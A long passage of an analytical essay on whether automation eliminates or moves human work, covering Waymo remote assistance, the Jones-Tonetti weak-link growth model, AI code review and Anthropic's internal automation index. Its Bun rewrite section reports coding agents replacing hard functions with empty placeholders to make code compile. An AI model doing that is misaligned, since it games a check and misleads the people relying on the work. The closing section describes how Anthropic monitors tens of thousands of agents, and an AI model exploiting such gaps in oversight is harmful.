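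According to Waymo's figures, in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and just over 400,000 rides a week, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. That works out to about 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for questions. The cars drove about ten miles per ride, including miles without a passenger, which would take a human driver half an hour at 20 miles an hour.

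Remote assistants are only part of the workforce. The first row of the table below uses Waymo's figures, and the other rows are assumptions chosen to show how different kinds of work change as a service grows.

| Human work | Minutes per ride at 400,000 rides a week | Minutes per ride at 4 million rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance, if staff grow in line with rides | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cleaning, charging and repair, at one hour per car per day | 3.2 | 3.2 |
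| Engineering and management, at 3,000 full-time staff | 18 | 1.8 |
| Total | About 23 | About 7 |
| Driving the same distance by hand | 30 | 30 |

On these assumptions, the smaller service saves little human time, because thousands of people are building a system that gives relatively few rides. The larger service saves most of the human time. A taxi firm with human drivers also needs cleaners, mechanics and managers, so the saving would be greater in both cases. Mindell's claim that automation moves human work fits this example well, but it leaves out how much of the work disappears.

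The new work that automation creates may not go to the people who lose work to it. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports a Gridwise analysis that found ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing alone can't show how much of the decline is due to Waymo.

### The San Francisco blackout

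Averages also obscure the times when the cars depend most on people. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go.

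Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that from about 5 p.m. these requests greatly exceeded the usual number, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

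This is close to what Bainbridge described, because people had little work on a normal day and then a lot at once on an abnormal one. But Waymo responded with more automation. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. The jam can be cited in support of Mindell's argument, and the fix against it.

### Machines that can handle surprises

All the machines in Mindell's sample were worse than people at general reasoning, which includes making sense of situations nobody prepared them for. That may be why people stayed involved. Mindell describes full autonomy as the idea that engineers have completely understood the task and its environment before the trip begins, and he objects that people on the spot notice things that are hard to foresee. But if a machine could work out for itself how to handle a surprise, its designers wouldn't have to foresee it. Mindell's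 sample is poor evidence about such a machine because it contains only weaker ones.

Horses once had a similar record. Railways took over long journeys but gave horses plenty of work hauling goods to and from stations, until lorries could do that work too. Someone in 1880 could have wrongly concluded that machines move horses' work without ending it.

The defenders' best reply is that machines' poor reasoning was only one reason people stayed involved. A car that reasons well still can't clean its own seats. Mindell says people are uncomfortable handing control of their driving to "a big, opaque corporation", and he expects military robots to stay linked to human commanders. The law also holds people responsible for what machines do. Even a very capable machine may get stuck. Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator* quotes a WIRED report that describes remote help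 as a backstop for cars that will run into new situations "indefinitely".

This reply shows that better reasoning alone would not be enough, but the other reasons for relying on people need not be permanent. Better robotic hands could handle the seats. Commanders may insist on staying in charge, but that is a choice about authority rather than a limit on what machines can do.

A machine that gets stuck could get help from another machine, just as the bookshop's programs rely on one another. The Defense Science Board supported its claim about supervision by noting that no soldier is fully autonomous either, but soldiers get their orders and help mostly from other soldiers.

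Driverless taxis also weaken the induction, because Waymo removed the driver without first building a machine with better general reasoning than people. It needed only a car that drives well enough and requests help when it is unsure. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations they have no script for. Even so, if a car can do this much without general reasoning, Mindell's sample probably understated what even limited machines could do.

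In 2017 Mindell put his position more cautiously. He told Robohub that the history of technology "does not predict the future", but that a historian who sees a recurring pattern can ask whether something fundamental lies behind it and whether innovation might change it. On this view, the past cases are a good reason to doubt promises of full autonomy within a few years, but a much weaker reason to rule it out altogether.

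### What would refute the claim

Suppose that Waymo closed its assistance centres and robots took over its depots. Someone who claims that automated systems always need a human-run context could still point to the engineers who wrote the software, the officials who license the cars and the passengers who choose where to go. If any person anywhere counts as part of that context, no evidence could refute the claim, and it would be useless for predicting anything.

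A measure such as human time per ride makes the claim testable, if people agree on whose time to count. Defenders could predict that the figure will level off well above zero, while critics could predict that it will keep falling.

The public data can't yet settle the question. Waymo's staffing figure is for a single date, and all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their remote staff step in. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) helps somewhat by requiring operators to report stoppages, which it defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

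*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026) analyses California's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, or about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Because the cars drove more empty miles, Hubbard's totals imply that help per ride rose, from about 3.3 to 4 times per 100 rides. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and if the count uses the Commission's definition, it leaves out questions that staff answered quickly. Even so, data of this kind could count for or against the claim.

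Defenders can reply that minutes are the wrong thing to measure. Waymo has a team of incident managers on duty day and night. If the same team served ten times as many rides, its time per ride would fall by 90%, but the company might need it just as much. This is a good reply, so dependence should also be tested by taking the people away and seeing how long the system keeps working.

Waymo would do badly on that test today. During the blackout, it suspended its service within an hour, even though its assistants were still working and had only fallen behind. A fleet that could carry passengers for years with nobody advising, cleaning or repairing it would show that driverless taxis don't need human workers. That would be true even if passengers still chose the destination and a city could still order the cars off the road.

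## The argument from bottlenecks

Waymo's remote assistants spend less than two minutes on an average ride, but the company suspended its service when they fell behind during the San Francisco blackout. Economists call a task like theirs a "weak link", which is so hard to replace that it limits total output no matter how cheap the other tasks become.

The idea comes partly from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. One bad seal can destroy a shuttle even if every other part works. The economist Michael Kremer developed an "O-ring" theory of economic development partly in response to the disaster, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

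If whole economies work like this, people could remain essential long after machines have taken over most of what they do:

1. Tasks are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the others.
2. Some tasks will resist automation for a long time.
3. Firms cannot reorganise production around those tasks.
4. So human work will limit output for a long time, however capable machines become at everything else.

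In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a mathematical model of weak links, fit it to US data and simulate the future. Their version of 29 March 2026 is marked as preliminary, with a warning that the numbers may change.

### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily people switch between two things when their relative price changes. Suppose tea becomes 10% cheaper compared with coffee. If people then drink about 20% more tea relative to coffee, the elasticity is 2. If they drink about 5% more, it is one half. Car bodies and wheels have an elasticity close to zero, because a car needs one body and four wheels whatever their prices.

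The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of one. If the elasticity between two goods is above one and one of them becomes cheaper, people buy so much more of it that its share of their spending grows. If the elasticity is below one, they buy more of the cheaper good but spend a smaller share of their money on it, and economists call the two goods complements.

### How the model works

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a fixed set of tasks. Total output, Y, depends on how much of each task, Yᵢ, the economy performs:

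Y = Z × (sum of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here αᵢ is the importance of a task, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and Z covers everything else that affects productivity, such as better products. The two economists set σ at 0.3, but the formula is easiest to understand when σ is one half and Z is 1. It then becomes

1/Y = sum of αᵢ/Yᵢ

This works like the length of a journey. If a traveller spends nine hours driving and one hour on a ferry, making the drive instant cuts the trip to one hour, but a faster car can't shorten it further. If the ferry stops running, she never arrives. Whenever σ is below one, every task is essential in this way. Output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some tasks, and it is zero if any task is missing.

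Within a single task, by contrast, people and machines are perfect substitutes:

Yᵢ = (machine productivity × machines) + (labour productivity × workers)

Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, so machines take over once

machine productivity ÷ cost of a machine ≥ labour productivity ÷ wage

Suppose a packer at the bookshop earns $20 an hour and packs 30 orders an hour, or 67 cents per order, while a robot costs $30 an hour. If the robot packs 40 orders an hour, it costs 75 cents per order, so the shop keeps the packer. At 45 orders an hour the two cost the same, and if the robot improves any further, the shop switches to it.

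At that point the switch itself saves the shop nothing. The savings come later, because the robot keeps improving and the packer mostly doesn't. Once the robot packs 90 orders an hour, each order costs 33 cents to pack. How much growth comes from automation therefore depends on whether we count only the switch, which contributes nothing, or also the machines' later improvement at tasks people used to do, which may contribute a great deal.

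### When some tasks become free

Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited while everything else stays as it was. If those tasks used to account for a share s of the value of output, total output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of substitution of one half, making an input with share s of GDP unlimited multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer.

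This calculation assumes that everyone stays in their old job, although people whose tasks were automated could help with the rest. To see how much that might add, suppose that people originally did all the tasks, that the tasks are equally important, and that people are equally good at each. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)² at an elasticity of one half. With half the tasks automated, for example, output doubles because those tasks no longer hold it back, and doubles again because each remaining task has twice as many people.

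The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of output that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.5, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.5, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Change is gradual for most of the way to full automation. At an elasticity of one half, and if displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks, output doubles each time the share of tasks done by humans halves. Going from 98% to 99% automation therefore has the same proportional effect as going from 0% to 50%. If machines took over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year, output would grow by about 2% a year, roughly the rate at which US income per person has grown since 1870. That could continue for centuries, because automating a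 fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year never eliminates them all.

But if machines take over the last task, human work no longer limits output. This threshold is why Karnofsky worries about automation that stops at 99%.

The limit disappears at 100% automation because automated tasks are assumed to be free and unlimited. Real machines would need land, energy and materials, which would still be scarce, so full automation would remove the human bottleneck but leave others.

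### Growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti first apply their model to the past, to explain the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. This growth averaged 1.2% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023.

They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Human improvement and all other sources together contributed zero or slightly less. This excludes the effect of more schooling, which official productivity figures already take out. Without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at writing an essay than a graduate in 1950 was.

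The estimate assumes that firms tend to automate tasks at which people are slow and expensive. The two economists defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving, but only at the tasks they already did. Those tasks become so cheap that further improvement hardly matters, while the tasks left to people limit output. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 disappears. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure is 57%. Stopping automation in 1987 would have eliminated at least 57% of carmakers' productivity growth over the following 30 years, and at least 20% of the computer industry's.

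### A chatbot's history of automation

To get these results, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead.

For each industry, the chatbot listed at least 100 essential tasks that existed both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do. It then estimated, at ten-year intervals, what percentage of each task was automated, and the two economists averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

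Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". A chatbot asked how far carmakers had automated a task in 1957 may give a plausible answer that no record supports. The answer also depends on how the chatbot divides up the work. A vehicle inspection, for example, can count as one task or about 20. The published instructions for the car industry also mistakenly refer to the "fraction of farms" that had automated each task. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

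If the true pace of automation were half the chatbot's estimate, the guaranteed lead of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The model could then no longer show that automation caused most of the growth since 1950. The arithmetic of weak links would still hold, but the history and the forecasts depend on the chatbot's estimate.

### Two speeds and three endings

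To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines then take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output again. They call this loop a flywheel and simulate it at two speeds.

At the historical speed, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. At the speed of the computer industry, where machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth nears 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. An infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped describing anything real, but the result still shows that weak links delay a growth explosion without necessarily preventing one.

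These numbers are still changing. An earlier version put the gain in 2060 at 19%. In his May 2026 slides for the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives 15%, and he raises his figure for growth in 2040 at the computer industry's speed to 13%.

What happens in the end depends on the last few tasks, about which the historical data reveal little. Jones and Tonetti therefore try three possibilities:

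| Tasks that stay with people | Growth in the long run | Labour share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Explodes | Falls to zero |
| A share that dwindles but never quite runs out | Keeps rising for a long time, and may explode | Stays at about 64% |
| 3% for ever | Slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve | Rises to 100% |

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, puts an explosion to infinite income about two centuries away at the historical speed of automation, even if machines eventually do everything. For the first 75 years, the growth paths in all three cases look the same. Someone living in 2090 might be unable to tell from growth figures whether the economy was heading for full automation or would always leave some work to humans.

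The last row matters most for which layer is dominant. Machines would do 97% of the tasks, yet almost all income would go to people, because machine work would be so plentiful that it cost next to nothing. The bookshop's lone technician earned little because the shop had no use for a second one. In the model, by contrast, more human work on the remaining tasks always raises output, so employers compete for every worker.

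### Whether tasks are strong complements

The choice of 0.3 for σ comes from research on how easily firms replace workers with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labor at about 0.3. Two other studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures because firms replace workers partly by automating new tasks.

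Computers give the argument some indirect support. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown. But the share did grow in the late 1990s, even as computers were getting much cheaper.

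The size of the GDP gain depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI made all cognitive work free, assuming that payments for this work make up a third of GDP. Their formula gives a rise in GDP of about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, and 50% at 0.5. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

The elasticity may also change as AI advances. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an elasticity describes small changes from the current position. Even if remote work can easily replace other work now, it may not once it is abundant, so the post rates the risk of bottlenecks higher than Barnett did. But the same point counts against any forecast that holds σ fixed for a century, including a cautious one, because firms and buyers with decades to adjust might find substitutes that today's estimates miss.

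Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a related objection. He was writing about an earlier version of the model, but its structure has not changed in the respects he discusses. He thinks the model's measurements of past growth are reasonable, but doubts that numbers fitted to past decades will stay the same through a change as large as recent progress in AI. Jones and Tonetti can point to their computer-industry scenario, which allows for a sharp break with the past, but that scenario speeds up the machines and does not change σ.

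A blogger who writes as Bayesian Investor makes a different objection, that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is right about whether the economy needs human workers but not about growth, because scarce electricity could limit output just as scarce labour could. Bayesian Investor expects such limits, including energy, to constrain growth after 2030.

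### How long the last tasks will resist

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal.

Bayesian Investor expects economic growth to depend on human workers only until about 2030. The forecast is based on robots matching a typical person at general labour by around the end of the decade, and it has growth reaching at least 30% a year by 2040. Part of the evidence is that AI systems can complete rapidly longer tasks in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Bayesian Investor adds that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

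The point about the data is fair. The inference from tests of cognitive work to physical work is much weaker, because a robot also needs hands that are good enough, cheap enough and available in large numbers. Jones uses driverless cars as a warning, since the shift to them is still under way more than 20 years after a 2005 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency.

Even so, the two sides disagree mainly about timing. Bayesian Investor thinks the model would produce fast growth if it assumed early general-purpose robots, and Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines have taken over the last weak links.

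Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way of doing each task. Their number would grow with investment in AI, so slow growth in the human workforce would no longer be the main constraint. But the machines already in the model can fill this role, and adding digital workers doesn't help with a task they can't do at all. The suggestion does raise a question about timing. In the simulations, automation advances smoothly from the easiest tasks to the hardest. A system that could learn any job done at a computer might take over a large block of those tasks almost at once, and no one could have predicted this from data on looms, tractors and spreadsheets.

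Coey also objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, whereas inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks. Jones himself notes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, which gives inventors a strong reason to work on them. He and Tonetti could reply that inventors have always had this incentive, so the historical pace of automation already includes its effect. That reply is weaker for the future, because if people did only 1% of tasks but received most of the income, the reward for automating one of those tasks would be far larger than any in the historical record.

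His other objections concern research. In the model, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, and the money then buys ideas of every kind. The model has no separate loop in which AI systems improve AI, and AI can't make ideas easier to find. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas keep getting harder to find, and represent this with an exponent of −2 on the existing stock of ideas.

A rough calculation shows how much that assumption matters. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the flywheel with a number, Φ, for the case in which human tasks dwindle but never run out. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and eventually settles at a steady rate if it is below. Φ is 0.95 at the historical speed, just under the threshold, and about 2 at the computer industry's speed. If AI made ideas easier to find, raising the exponent from −2 to −1 with nothing else changed, Φ at the historical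 speed would rise to about 1.4.

That would change the long-run result from steady growth to an explosion, but not a quick one. The paper approximates the waiting time as 1 / ((Φ − 1) × the initial growth rate). This gives 23 years at the computer industry's speed, and about 125 years with Φ at 1.4 and initial growth of 2%. For a much earlier explosion, AI would also have to raise growth soon, or do something the model leaves out. Coey accepts that proposing extra features is far easier than building a model that contains them.

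### Reorganising around weak links

Grace's toaster eliminated a hard task without requiring a machine that could do it the way people did. If firms can often redesign work in this way, a task that resists automation may not delay them for long.

Jones and Tonetti allow for some redesign. Their list of tasks is fixed, but firms can invent new procedures for each one. Farmers have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with satellite-guided tractors. A barcode would also count as a new procedure for identifying a book. Past growth averaged only about 2% a year, even with the benefit of such inventions.

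The model does not account for tasks being dropped altogether. A bookshop that switches to e-books needs no packing or delivery, so it no longer matters whether robots can pack. This works only if readers accept e-books in place of printed books, so the argument again depends on elasticity. The switch also takes time, and Conversable Economist adds that organisational and political change can themselves be weak links.

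A firm may also gain by putting the same tasks in a different order. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that AI is more likely to carry out a step in a workflow when it also carries out the steps next to it. In their theory, the gains depend on both how many steps suit AI and how those steps cluster. If a manager must approve a book order halfway through a chain of ten steps, the software has to stop and wait. If the approval can move to the end, the software can run nine steps without a break, though the manager must still approve the order. Firms that haven't reordered their work may therefore be getting less from AI than they could, which might be one reason why a surge in coding has produced a much smaller rise in software releases.

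Coey points out that people and machines might also do the hardest tasks together. The model treats them as substitutes within each task, so a better machine never makes a person faster at a task that people still do. But an electrician with an AI system that traces hidden wiring might rewire a building in half the time.

The model's defenders could split the job into finer tasks. The machine would trace the wires, and the electrician would pull the cable at the old speed. Jones applies similar reasoning to radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, which Jones attributes to the other work they do besides reading scans. Splitting tasks this way keeps the model consistent but makes one of its main claims harder to test. If every part of a job that a machine speeds up counts as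 a separate task, the remaining human work will look slow to improve by definition.

Bayesian Investor questions whether growth needs all these tasks. Professional sport and care for people with dementia might resist automation, but they "won't be tasks that are needed for expanding Elon Musk's empire". A company doesn't need more kindergarten classes to build more robots and rockets. Jones and Tonetti assume in their model that every task is essential, so an economy that kept adding rockets while the amount of care stayed the same would soon grow very little.

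Both can be right because they define output differently. If output means what people want to consume, scarce care does limit it, and people spend a growing share of their income on care as everything else gets cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. But scarce care may not limit output at all if output means how many machines an economy can build. Restrepo accordingly uses "bottleneck" only for work that must expand, or become ever more valuable, if output is to grow without limit. An economy could therefore depend on people for much of what its consumers value and still keep building more machines without them.

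## Evidence from software, AI research and other computer work

Programmers make software in stages that leave dated records, so researchers can see which steps the rest of the work depends on people to do, and whether those steps change over time. Software is also among the kinds of work that AI has changed most, so if machines are becoming able to work without people, early signs should appear here. The records might instead show people shifting from writing code to choosing what to build, checking it and deciding when to release it.

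### From writing code to releasing it

A programmer saves each batch of related changes as a "commit", then submits one or more commits in a "pull request" for colleagues to review before they become part of the shared program. From time to time, the team packages the program as a numbered release for its users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used public activity and Microsoft's internal records to work out when each developer first adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with developers from the same year would have been less reliable, because many who appear not to use AI now use it privately.

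The tools came in three generations. Programs that suggest code as the developer types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that edit code while the developer watches took the increase to 140%, and adding agents that complete an assigned task on their own took it to 180%. But the gains shrink at each later stage:

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
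|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human weak links. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one stage's output and the effort that goes into the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. Suppose a stage depends equally on incoming code and on the effort of the people who handle it, and that effort stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.25, 2.8 times as much code raises the stage's output by 24%. With 17.3 times as much code, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

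The estimate supports weak links less than it appears to, because the three economists derived it from the same shrinking gains it is supposed to explain. Counting releases may also understate AI's contribution, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one that corrects a spelling mistake.

But data on app usage suggest that the shortfall is real. The three economists also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. If the second explanation is right, part of the bottleneck is users' attention, which no coding tool can increase. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI might be helping more.

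The model also assumes that AI-written code has no value until a person has reviewed it, except in the limiting case where it needs no review. Some companies no longer act on that assumption.

### Who reviews the code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

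The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of the April pull requests as written by AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and could attribute an increase of about 46% to AI. They are more confident about the direction of this effect than its size because developers chose when to start using the tools.

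The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. It coped mainly by giving the work to software. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and most of their extra reviews were approvals with no comment.

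Human work per pull request fell, but the total amount of human review probably grew. On these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. Total human work also rose in the imaginary bookshop when lower prices brought in more orders.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise after human review was cut, and programmers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. If human review were essential, cutting it should have done some visible harm. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures can miss serious incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. A company might gradually lose its understanding of its own software and not notice for years.

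The company was also unusually well suited to using AI, with no spending limits and plenty of new code. In codebases started before 2022, the developers' gain was only about 12%, too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

The evidence from public code is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate stayed roughly level. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", a label that suggests people running many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024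 to below 30%. Coding agents had not yet come into use in early 2024, so these people were already working with little review before then.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, where outsiders can propose changes, most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect maintainers to check strangers' work more carefully.

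These findings count against the premise that firms cannot reorganise production around weak links. A human weak link limits output only as long as somebody insists on keeping it. The company could reduce human code review without an AI system that reviews code as well as a good engineer, because it accepted a different kind of checking, which may or may not have been wise.

### One engineer and 64 agents

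The reduction in human work was much larger in the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The work took 11 days. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

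Sumner works for Anthropic, which develops Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. He used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. He was reporting on his own work and praising his employer's product.

Sumner began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new language, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. Other agents worked out rules for managing memory and put them in a second document. Sumner read both and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each task, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changes but none of the author's reasoning, which should have made them less likely to share its mistakes.

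The agents also made mistakes that a person had to notice. Some ran commands that disrupted the others' files. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions rather than repairing the code by hand, and the agents continued working.

The new version added just over a million lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read about 96 lines a minute for 16 hours a day. He says he read a lot of the code, but he relied mainly on the reviewing agents and on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. After every test passed on every type of computer, he tried some commands himself and merged the code.

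The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner reports that the new version introduced 19 faults, all since fixed, and removed 128 old ones. Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This supports the claim that Anthropic was already using the new version, but it doesn't show how reliable the code is.

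If three engineers work 250 days a year each, Sumner's 11 days replaced about 750 days of human work. This comparison favors AI because it leaves out the repairs and security checks after the merge. It also depends on an unusual task. The old program specified almost exactly what the new one should do, and the agents could use the tests to check whether they had succeeded. People had spent years producing the program and the tests, and an engineer asked to invent a product would have neither.

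Here, human work shrank and shifted towards directing and overseeing the agents. Sumner chose the goal, designed the process, watched for failures and decided when to merge, while agents did nearly all the writing and most of the reviewing. The tests replaced much of the judgement that reviewers would otherwise have had to exercise on each change. As with Grace's toaster, people exercised that judgement in advance, when preparing the surroundings.

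### Anthropic's automation index

AI companies also use AI to develop AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI:

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involved |
| AL1 and AL2 | People, with AI assisting |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction |
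| AL4, "leads" | AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution |

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

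凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report in Chinese, explains how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI divided each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

At AL4 a person still writes the prompt and supervises, so the word "leads" is easy to misread. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls the work "driven by" Claude, which could suggest that people are no longer involved. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic is not claiming that Claude can build its successor by itself. The figure also doesn't mean that Anthropic needs 26% fewer researchers or that its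 research is 26% faster, because a task can move from AL3 to AL4 while the person in charge spends just as long on it.

The rise may also overstate how quickly the systems improved. AL3 and AL4 differ in how closely a person directs the work, so a grader has to choose a cutoff between them. If many tasks were just below that cutoff in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of them above it. Anthropic acknowledges the problem of using AI to rate AI, and no outsider has repeated the exercise. A task list drawn from model development may also miss new human tasks that automation creates, such as deciding which of several hundred finished experiments deserve attention.

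Anthropic's figures on supervision may be better evidence of where human involvement has moved. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week for more automated checks, and sent the 50 or so most urgent to people. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two records per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million records a week. People therefore look at roughly one record per one to two million through this channel.

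In these figures, most of the supervisors are machines, and people handle what those machines pass on. Engineers also see agents' work whenever they use the results. The automated systems form each other's surroundings, with people still at the outer edge.

### Doing research and judging it

AI systems have become good at repeating research people have already done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test that gives a system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Published results, like the tests for Bun, give a system a way to check whether it has finished.

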